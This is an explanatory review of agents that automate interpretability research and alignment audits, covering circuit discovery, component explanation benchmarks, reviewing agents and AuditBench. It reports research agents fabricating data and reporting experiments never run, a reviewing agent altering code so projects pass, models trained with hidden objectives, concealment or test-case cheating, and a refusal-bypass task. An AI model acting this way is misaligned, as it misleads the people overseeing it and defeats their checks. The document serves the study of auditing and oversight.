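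The shared heads explain part of this. When Jiang and Zhang removed the overlap, the second set no longer had a clear effect on predictions just after the start marker. But both sets still mattered for predicting newlines, raising the loss by 6.58 and 1.68 nats (a unit of prediction error) more than random heads did. A researcher who found only one set could easily have mistaken it for the whole circuit.

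The signal used to choose the heads was also misleading. Interfering with the gates of the first set changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the original Mamba, interfering with the gates strongly affected predictions near the start marker.

Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a gate spreads the work across overlapping groups of heads, though the models also differ in other ways. They recommend selecting units with a second method as well, then disabling those that only one method finds. This takes just two extra experiments and would be sensible to include in any automated rebuild.

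### Treating a whole block as one unit

Circuits can also connect features instead of components. A transcoder is a sparse network similar to an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from its input, so its features describe what the block does. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* how to combine transcoders for a transformer's MLPs into a circuit. The method holds the attention patterns fixed so that one feature's direct effect on another can be calculated exactly, but the resulting circuit often misses the features that determine where attention goes.

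Each Mamba block both moves information between tokens and transforms it, so there is no separate MLP for a transcoder to replace. A 2026 blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, instead trains a transcoder to imitate the whole block. The post traces where a feature's input came from by expanding the recurrence into a sum over earlier tokens and treating each channel as if it were an attention head.

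In one example, a small four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories predicts "hungry" after "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", and a food-related feature is active in its second layer. The tracing procedure connects this feature to channel 920 in the first layer, which carries information from the word "eat". Artificially activating the feature after "I'm so" changes the model's top prediction from "excited" to "hungry".

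This experiment confirms that the feature affects the prediction but doesn't test the path back to "eat", which would require patching channel 920. The method also treats the convolution as a rescaling of each token, but in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's study, convolution moved names by one token. On a similar task, the procedure could attribute information to the wrong token.

Another problem with using the whole block as the unit is that the transcoder, as the post's formulas define it, receives only the current token's vector, while the real block also uses its state. The transcoder therefore can't reproduce information that the block retrieves from earlier tokens unless the current vector also contains it. The post doesn't report reconstruction error, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

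### An agent that prunes a fixed graph

MechRL automates the search for circuits. Its agent is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model. It works on GPT-2 small, represented as a graph with 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output. EAP-IG first reduces the roughly 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. At each step, the agent can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one node's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

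Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours and then tested it on seven others. For the six with known circuits, it recovered most or all of the components that earlier researchers had identified. Some extra training on each new behaviour improved the results. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Khadka calculates faithfulness from the model's full next-token probabilities.

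| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun (new to the agent) | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism (new to the agent) | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism (new to the agent) | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC usually finds the smallest circuits, and EAP-IG needs the least compute. MechRL needs about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 per behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but its initial training took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training for each new behaviour took about 40,000 more. MechRL's advantage is that it can reuse what it has learned about pruning.

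That advantage may not extend to a new architecture. The agent's description of each edge includes whether it connects attention heads or MLPs, and whether it feeds a head's query, key or value. That description cannot represent a recurrent state, so someone would have to redesign the agent's inputs, build a new graph and probably train the agent again. The graph would also have to stay small. Khadka left out induction because its circuit in GPT-2 small is so spread out that the agent would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

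### Could an agent draw the graph?

A narrow search of research papers found no agent that decides for itself how to divide a model into parts, though one may exist. MechRL came closest, but in all the published examples here, a person defines the parts.

Faithfulness alone would be a poor guide for an agent choosing a circuit's units. A graph with the entire model as its only node is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Very small units can also be a problem, since a circuit of thousands of neurons may be accurate but hard to understand. The agent would need to look for a small number of units that it can change separately and whose effects on new prompts it can predict.

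Part of this search already looks feasible. Zeng and colleagues found the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B by treating three consecutive recurrent layers as one unit. A 32-layer model has only 528 possible runs of consecutive layers, including single layers, so a program could transplant each in turn. An agent would find it harder to realise that runs of layers are worth trying, and to design a pair of prompts that reveals what they do. Agents that can write adapters for hybrid models can probably write the code for this experiment, but we don't yet know whether they would choose good units. A fair test would use an architecture whose circuits nobody has published.

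## How accurately agents explain what components do

Once a circuit has been located, someone still has to work out what each of its components does. In the Mary and John circuit, that meant discovering that some heads detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one. Such explanations are harder to check than feature labels, which only have to predict when a feature is active. An explanation of a component has to describe how it turns its input into its output and how this helps the model do its task.

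### One component, from observation to verdict

Khan, Kohli and colleagues introduced the agent HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* HyVE starts with a circuit that has already been located and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, then studies one component at a time.

One of its test models is a two-layer transformer that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit consists of an MLP in the first layer and an attention head in the second. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE examined the MLP as follows:

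1. **Observe.** It wrote code to record the MLP's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other.
2. **State a hypothesis.** It proposed that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x", whatever its position.
3. **Design an intervention.** If the hypothesis is right, replacing the MLP's output for "x" with its output for "c" should make the rest of the model treat that letter as a "c".
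4. **Run it.** The patch produced 97% of the expected change, and the reverse patch produced 99%.
5. **Keep or reject.** HyVE kept the hypothesis, which matches the program the model was built to follow.

HyVE is instructed to reject a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous. It then proposes another, and can see the rejected one as it does so. It stops after three hypotheses, and if it has rejected them all, it keeps the last as a tentative explanation.

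HyVE needed two attempts to explain head 16.1 of Llama-3-8B, which is part of a circuit for sums such as A + B + C. The head attends mostly to C, so HyVE first proposed that it was the main head carrying C to the last token. Disabling the head had no effect on accuracy, which ruled this out. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup, and disabled it together with two other heads that carry C. This lowered accuracy more than disabling only the other two, so HyVE kept the new hypothesis. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with the other two heads disabled and 12% with all three disabled.

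### Scores on circuits with known answers

To score such explanations, Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings they already knew. They used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that each follow a short program. A compiler turns each program into a transformer in which every component has a known function. Further training makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each function in a known place. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components in 84 of these models back to the programs and wrote a reference explanation for each component. They call the result AgenticInterpBench.

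For each component, HyVE writes a description and chooses one of five tags. An indicator detects a property of a token, a mapper transforms a value, and a combiner merges several signals. An aggregator summarises information across positions, for example by counting, and a router moves information from one position to another. HyVE also has to work out the whole circuit's task.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
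|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct tasks | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tags are fairly easy to guess because all the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and all the indicators, mappers and combiners are MLPs. Someone who knew the benchmark's proportions could call every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, and be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without running an experiment. Claude clearly beat that with 79%, while Qwen barely did with 67%.

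Task accuracy has a similar weakness, because an agent can often infer the task from the examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, with the same language model and information as HyVE but no fixed procedure. It named the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model under study in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12 cases and never loaded the model in the other 4.

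Description quality is the most informative of the three scores and the lowest. Two language models graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower grade counted. In a check on 68 descriptions, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades. The best average was 0.59, so descriptions were often incomplete or contained an error.

HyVE's description of the attention head in the circuit that tracks the fraction of x's was right about what the head computes but wrong about how. HyVE correctly wrote that the head combines the MLP's signals from earlier positions into a running fraction, but added that it attends preferentially to the x's. The head actually attends equally to all positions so far. It averages the signals it reads, which are effectively 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else, so equal attention gives the right fraction, while attention to the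 x's alone would always give 1.

### Testing is harder than guessing

The stronger language models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. A researcher scored this fit from 0 to 2 on a sample of 17 components, and GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower on the same scale, with GPT-5.4 averaging 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24. However, the human judges agreed with one another less about these scores than about the descriptions.

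One plan for the fraction-tracking head was to replace its output with an average and see whether the model's answers got worse. Worse answers would show that the head matters, but the test couldn't distinguish equal attention from a preference for x's, so it could succeed without revealing the error in the description.

Agents also need to write working code to carry out their plans. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Common mistakes across the models included arrays of the wrong shape, misused TransformerLens functions, and positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the text. An unfamiliar architecture would probably cause more of these errors, since an agent would have fewer examples of working code to follow. Newer models write better code, which should offset some of this.

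Testing improved the final descriptions only a little. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept each first hypothesis, description quality fell by 0.07 for Claude, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.01 for the other two models. Because the first guess accounts for most of the score, and a sensible guess is often right on small algorithmic tasks, these results are a poor basis for predicting how well agents would explain mechanisms that nobody has seen before.

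The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B was a more realistic test. It had ten components, including four that look important but aren't. For example, when researchers applied the logit lens to the output of the last layer's MLP, the right answer was among the top five tokens for 57% of prompts. Yet disabling that MLP reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Three people graded each description, and the majority decided.

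| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often took a component's apparent link to the answer as proof that the model used that component. Gemini had written the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench, so success on the benchmark's small circuits did not predict success on this one. One circuit can't establish a general ranking, but it shows that choosing an agent for a new architecture by its benchmark score could be a serious mistake.

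Tan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEScientist-Bench* that newer models still have trouble interpreting experiments. They asked agents to find which of 131,072 SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote texts that did and did not involve the concept and could see how strongly each feature responded. Kimi K3 had the best overall score among the agents, 65.8, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 65.4. Features chosen by human experts scored 85.6.

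The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the concept and little else, scoring 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. They did much worse when the test was whether amplifying the feature made the model write about the concept, with the best agent scoring 31.5 and the experts 57.8. The gap is partly due to the setup, because the agents' search tool returned only activations, so they had to choose a feature without seeing how it affected the model's writing. But Tan, He and colleagues also found that agents often misread the measurements they did have, even after designing good comparisons.

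### Six published circuits

Before AgenticInterpBench, the obvious way to test an agent was to check whether it reached the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits from earlier papers, including the Mary and John circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The largest circuit has 64 attention heads.

The agent ran three times on every component and made 6,382 tool calls in total. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with the published descriptions for that circuit and picked the closest match. The agent scored fairly well, but no more consistently than the one-shot labeller, whose fixed set of results included patches with randomly chosen prompts.

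This scoring method can be generous. The greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years, has only two published groups of components: heads that find the starting year and MLPs that favour later years. GPT-5 therefore had only two descriptions to choose from. An explanation could also contain errors and still be closest to the right description.

The agent's account of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small shows how this might happen. At the final "to", the head put between 0.81 and 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name in the first three prompts. The agent tested other verbs, swapped the order of the names and tried prompts with three people. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that name. The claim that 9.9 promotes the name matches the published account, in which 9.9 is a name mover. But in that account, earlier heads identify the repeated name and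 steer 9.9 away from it. The agent studied each component separately, so it had little chance of discovering that 9.9 depends on other heads to choose the name.

Human descriptions can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would score lower because its answer disagreed with the label.

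A group of 40 heads in LLaMA-7B has the same problem. They are part of a circuit that answers questions about which object is in which box, and their published description is that they retrieve the right object. Over 500 examples, head 15.5 attended most strongly to the right object 90% of the time, but head 24.5 did so only 17% of the time. A logit lens on head 24.5's output ranked a wrong object first in 66% of cases, so a single description can't be accurate for both heads.

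Scoring only the final explanation also ignores how an agent reached it. Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote new prompts to find out where its hypotheses failed, which the one-shot labeller could not do. They regard this as an important advantage, and it may well be, but there is little evidence so far that the extra experiments made the explanations more accurate. If they did, a better scoring method should be able to show it.

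### Reasoning or recall?

The most serious problem for a hedge is that the language model may have already memorized the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed all three main name movers and described what they do. It also named most of the other heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, had memorized parts of the circuit too.

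This would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the experiments and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. One exception, a one-shot explanation of head 9.9, used the phrase "name mover". Even with this knowledge, neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly.

Claude could also make good guesses about circuits it hadn't memorized. When asked about the circuit for objects in boxes, it said it had no specific information, then outlined an algorithm much like the published one. Common tasks have a limited number of plausible solutions, and a model trained on the interpretability literature has learned many of them.

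To find out whether the systems used their experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted them. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The results are accurate at α = 0 and pure noise at α = 1. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.02 on "store", and the shuffle swaps the two values. At α = 0.5, both words get 0.41. At α = 0.9, "Mary" gets about 0.10 and "store" about 0.72, so the head appears to the agent to attend to the wrong word.

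On the Mary and John circuit, both systems did almost as well with moderate noise as without it, but much worse once the noise level α rose above 0.7. If they had relied purely on memory, noise would have made no difference. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the results reminded them of what they had already learned about the circuit. A model that recognises a name mover from a clear attention pattern, then fills in the rest from memory, would also fail when noise hides the pattern.

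Good performance at moderate noise is also ambiguous, because the agent could have relied on memory or on analysis. Analysis could still succeed because the true pattern favours the recipient in every prompt, while a shuffle is likely to favour different words in different prompts.

Scores on famous circuits probably overstate how well an agent would do on a new architecture, where it couldn't recall the answer. It could still make educated guesses, but they might mislead it. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, an agent relying on the familiar account of retrieval would have no reason to look for the Address block of recurrent layers.

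AgenticInterpBench mostly avoids the problem of recall, but it covers only transformers, as does Haklay and colleagues' study. There is no comparable measurement for recurrent layers. A good next step would be to train small hybrid models to follow known programs, as InterpBench does for transformers. Researchers could then score an agent's explanations of a recurrent layer without first having to explain it themselves.

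### A swap test that needs no published answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to check an agent's work without reference explanations. Their system describes every component, then groups those with similar roles. If two attention heads in a group do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions.

The test makes two kinds of swap for each pair of heads. One exchanges the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends. The other exchanges the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it passes on. After each swap, the researchers measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero if they are unchanged. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

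dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD from swapping KQ + √JSD from swapping OV)

averaged over 40 prompts. If the two values of √JSD are 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the distance is 0.2.

A silhouette score then measures how well the groups fit these distances. For each head,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. It is negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit.

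| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but their average scores are usually well below those of the published groups. Again, neither system is consistently better than the other. Even the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21, which could mean that the groups overlap in function or that swapping weights is a crude measure of similarity.

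Results also varied from run to run. On the acronym circuit, the best run of each system scored 0.30, higher than the published groups. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones. A researcher could therefore run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the highest silhouette score, without knowing the right answer.

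The swap test checks the groups but not the descriptions, which is a serious limitation. An agent that correctly grouped the name movers but described them as detecting punctuation would score the same as one that described them correctly.

### What could replace the swap in a recurrent layer

The test as defined works only for attention heads, because it swaps query, key, value and output weights. Some recurrent layers have similar parts. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, also computes queries, keys and values, so a researcher could swap the query and key weights in one test and the value and output weights in another. Testing the gates would require a third swap.

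These swaps would be harder to interpret in Gated DeltaNet than in an attention head, because the keys determine both where new information goes and which old information the layer erases. A large change after a swap could mean that the two heads respond to different things, or only that one has erased something the other would have kept.

The number of comparisons could be another obstacle. Testing every pair of the 18 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit takes 153 comparisons. Jiang and Zhang selected 254 heads in Mamba-2 for their response to the start of a text, and testing every pair of those would take 32,131. The test also requires both components to have weights of the same shape, so it couldn't directly compare a softmax head with a recurrent one in a hybrid model.

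Exchanging activations instead of weights would not require matching shapes. Zeng and colleagues came close to this when they transplanted Address blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. An automated version could copy their design, including the control for whether the fitted maps between the two models produce the result on their own. But someone would still have to decide which consecutive layers to treat as one unit.

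### Reviewing what agents produce

Agents can produce explanations faster than people can check them, so developers have started to automate the checking too. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), by the interpretability research company Goodfire, reports that the company's agents were too optimistic. Some made up data when a bug stopped them from getting real results. Others presented weak results as meaningful, or accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. There is no test for whether a research conclusion is true, as there is for whether a program works.

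Goodfire has a second agent look for errors, either during an experiment or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also recommends giving several agents the same question, since agreement between them is a form of replication. This works less well if the agents all use the same language model and overlook the same things, or if they have all memorized the same paper.

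Tan (2025) describes more basic failures in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about a reviewing agent called MechEvalAgent. Some agents reported experiments that their code never ran. One "validated" a circuit by checking whether its components were on the list it had started with. An agent's explanations could also be deliberately misleading, which is another reason to check them against the code and data.

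MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code, evaluates interpretability research by rerunning the experiments. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether a fresh run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten answering open questions, and people produced the other ten.

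In one of the replications, on the Mary and John task, the circuit the agent proposed had −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly favored the wrong one. The agent still concluded that the results strongly supported its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components, but the agent still described the circuit as important.

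MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 others. Agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues took away the agent's access to the code or its ability to run the code. This is strong evidence that a reviewer needs to repeat a project's experiments rather than rely on its report alone.

The 51 extra problems overstate MechEvalAgent's advantage over human reviewers, because Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a problem if any run reported it, while only one person reviewed each project. A fair comparison would give people three attempts as well. Still, the extra problems include several real faults that the human reviewers had missed. For example, one score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on a fresh run because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples.

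The reviewing agent also needs supervision. In early tests, it sometimes changed the code it was reviewing so that the project would pass, even though it had been told not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. Tan points out that nobody yet knows how to properly evaluate such an agent.

For a new architecture, rerunning an agent's experiments has a clear advantage over comparing its explanations with published work, because it doesn't require a published answer. Rerunning exposed an agent that ignored a result of −4.2% in GPT-2, and it would catch the same error in a hybrid model. It would be less likely to reveal that an agent had chosen the wrong units to study if the experiment was otherwise well run, since the code and the report would match.

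Some research agents now include such checks in their procedure. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which one agent runs the experiments and another verifies that the reported results come from completed runs. The second agent also repeats successful tests with other methods, data or models. The developers measured reliability partly by having the system reproduce 16 existing papers, so recall of those papers could again have helped. They also used it to look for mechanisms that nobody had described.

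One of these is about the difference between facts and other people's beliefs. Suppose a model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found that disabling head 4.1 reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about facts remained at 71%. Disabling a different group of heads reduced accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

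These opposite effects are better evidence than a match with a published label, because they show that the model uses the two sets of heads differently. But they have more than one possible explanation. The second group might keep track of what is true, or it might just stop the model from repeating the place it has just read, which would also explain why accuracy on beliefs rose to 100%. To tell these apart, an agent could add a third place to the prompt that isn't anyone's belief and see whether the model starts repeating it. None of these tests requires attention heads, so an agent could try them on any parts of a recurrent model that it can disable separately.

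## Auditing a new model with automated investigators

An alignment audit looks directly for hidden goals and unwanted behaviours, and much of the work is talking to the model. Developers may therefore not need to explain every circuit in a new model to find out whether it has a hidden goal. If agents can audit models well on any architecture, developers could answer some safety questions before anyone finishes rebuilding interpretability tools for a new one.

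### From human auditors to agents

Researchers measure how well audits work with a game in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Three of four human teams uncovered the objective, using techniques that included SAEs.

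People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt. Researchers can therefore compare many versions of an agent on the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes three such agents built at Anthropic.

One investigator with interpretability tools played the game that Marks and colleagues had designed. It found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when many investigators ran in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings.

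That is a smaller gain than it seems. If the runs were independent and the outer loop always recognised a correct finding, n runs would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

which already reaches 43% at n = 4. Pooling many runs should have done better, so either the runs repeated one another's mistakes or the outer loop passed over some correct findings.

One of the two other agents writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and when Anthropic used it on Claude 4, it found that some long conversations drifted into mystical language.

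In January 2026, Anthropic reported a test closer to real practice. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, three of which researchers had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. Without knowing which were which, the person identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the three models to evade detection, so the test shows only that an audit can catch a model that does little to hide its sabotage.

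### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets in *AuditBench*, training four models to show each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For instance, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

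All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B, a standard transformer. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour.

Many of the models then described the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them not to disclose it. They trained half of each group on replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and for the rest they used a stronger method that also penalised replies that revealed it. In the version of the benchmark they announced in March 2026, the stronger method reduced the rate of admissions from about 51% to 2% in the models trained on documents.

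The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. An audit goes as follows:

1. The agent receives one of the models and an instruction to find the planted behaviour.
2. It chats with the model, changes its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and can use one extra tool.
3. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to ten guesses.
4. A separate language model compares the guesses with the known behaviour. The audit counts as a success if any of the ten is right.

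Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times per model, or 896 times for each of 12 tools and for chat alone.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
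| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in text completion it continues raw text with no chat format. All three can get the model to reveal things it has learned not to mention as an assistant. They made no difference when the investigator had to operate them itself, but they worked when a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

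User sampling was especially good at exposing contextual optimism. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because it had seen such users in training. The investigator then tested how the model treated users from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. None of the tools that read or change activations helped expose this behaviour.

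Those five internal tools gave mixed results. They were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate changed by less than a point. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from demonstrations.

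Each of these four groups has 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Much of the loss comes from honesty steering, which is meant to make the model more truthful. Based on these figures, the other four tools improved on plain chat by about 3 points on average.

The scoring makes the agents look more useful than they would be in a real audit. If an agent made ten guesses and only one was right, nobody would know which one. A developer who pooled 16 runs could end up with 160 suspicions to check. A real auditor also needs to know how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a harmless model, and the success rates don't show this because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour.

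Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, and a stronger investigator would probably score higher. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help from a scaffold, the code that organises how an agent uses a tool.

### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested their tools during development by checking whether a tool's output alone contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

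In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin its reply with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

A tool can also distract an investigator from a method that was working. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

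The last cause will probably matter most on an unfamiliar architecture. An agent can have the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed test cases. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

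In the successful cases, the feature pointed almost directly to the answer. One group of models expressed doubts about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. In a version trained on documents, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With SAEs, it saw features for AI governance and regulation, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 by prefilling with a helper model, a method that doesn't use the tested model's internals.

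### An agent that reads circuits

A list of features doesn't show how they affect one another. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, instead gives agents an attribution graph, which breaks a computation into transcoder features and has edges that record how one feature affects the next. Experts can need hours to draw a conclusion about safety from such a graph.

In Circuit Oracle, a user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. Several agents then look for an answer by following the edges of the graph from feature to feature. The agents need no extra training, but for each kind of task the user supplies a prompt and tools, such as one that steers the model along a transcoder feature.

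Tan, Kabir and colleagues tested the system on three tasks that stand in for real safety work:

- finding spurious features in the circuits behind a probe, where the probe may have learned an accidental pattern instead of the intended one;
- extracting hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned to keep it back;
- getting around a model's refusals by intervening on its features.

On each task, the system did at least as well as a method designed for that task that didn't use the graph. A general system that matches specialised methods is useful because a developer with a new question wouldn't have to design a new method. The results don't yet show that an audit needs the graph, since the simpler methods may have been just as good on some tasks. The third task is the most convincing use of the model's internals, because an intervention that changes the model's behaviour confirms that the features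 affect it.

### Which audit tools depend on the architecture

Auditing tools differ greatly in how much of a rebuild they have to wait for.

| Tool | What it needs on a new architecture |
|---|---|
| Conversation, prefilling, user sampling, text completion | Nothing, as long as the model reads and writes text |
| Comparing a fine-tuned model's outputs with its base model's | The base model |
| Comparing the two models' weights | The base model, and a choice of which weight matrices to compare |
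| Steering | Access to activations, and new vectors |
| Probes and activation oracles | Access to activations, and new training |
| SAEs | Access to activations, a new dictionary and new labels |
| Logit lens | A stream that the unembedding can read at any depth |
| Attribution graphs | New transcoders, and new rules for connecting their features |

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes the two comparisons with a base model. One method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the differences between the two models' next-token scores. The other works on the weights. Any matrix of weight changes can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

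W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The method keeps only the largest part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, because of the finding that fine-tuning concentrates a planted behaviour there. The formula doesn't refer to attention, so in principle it would also work on a recurrent layer's matrices. But both models must have the same architecture. A developer could use the method to find out what fine-tuning did to a new hybrid, but not how the hybrid differs from the transformer it replaced, because their matrices don't correspond.

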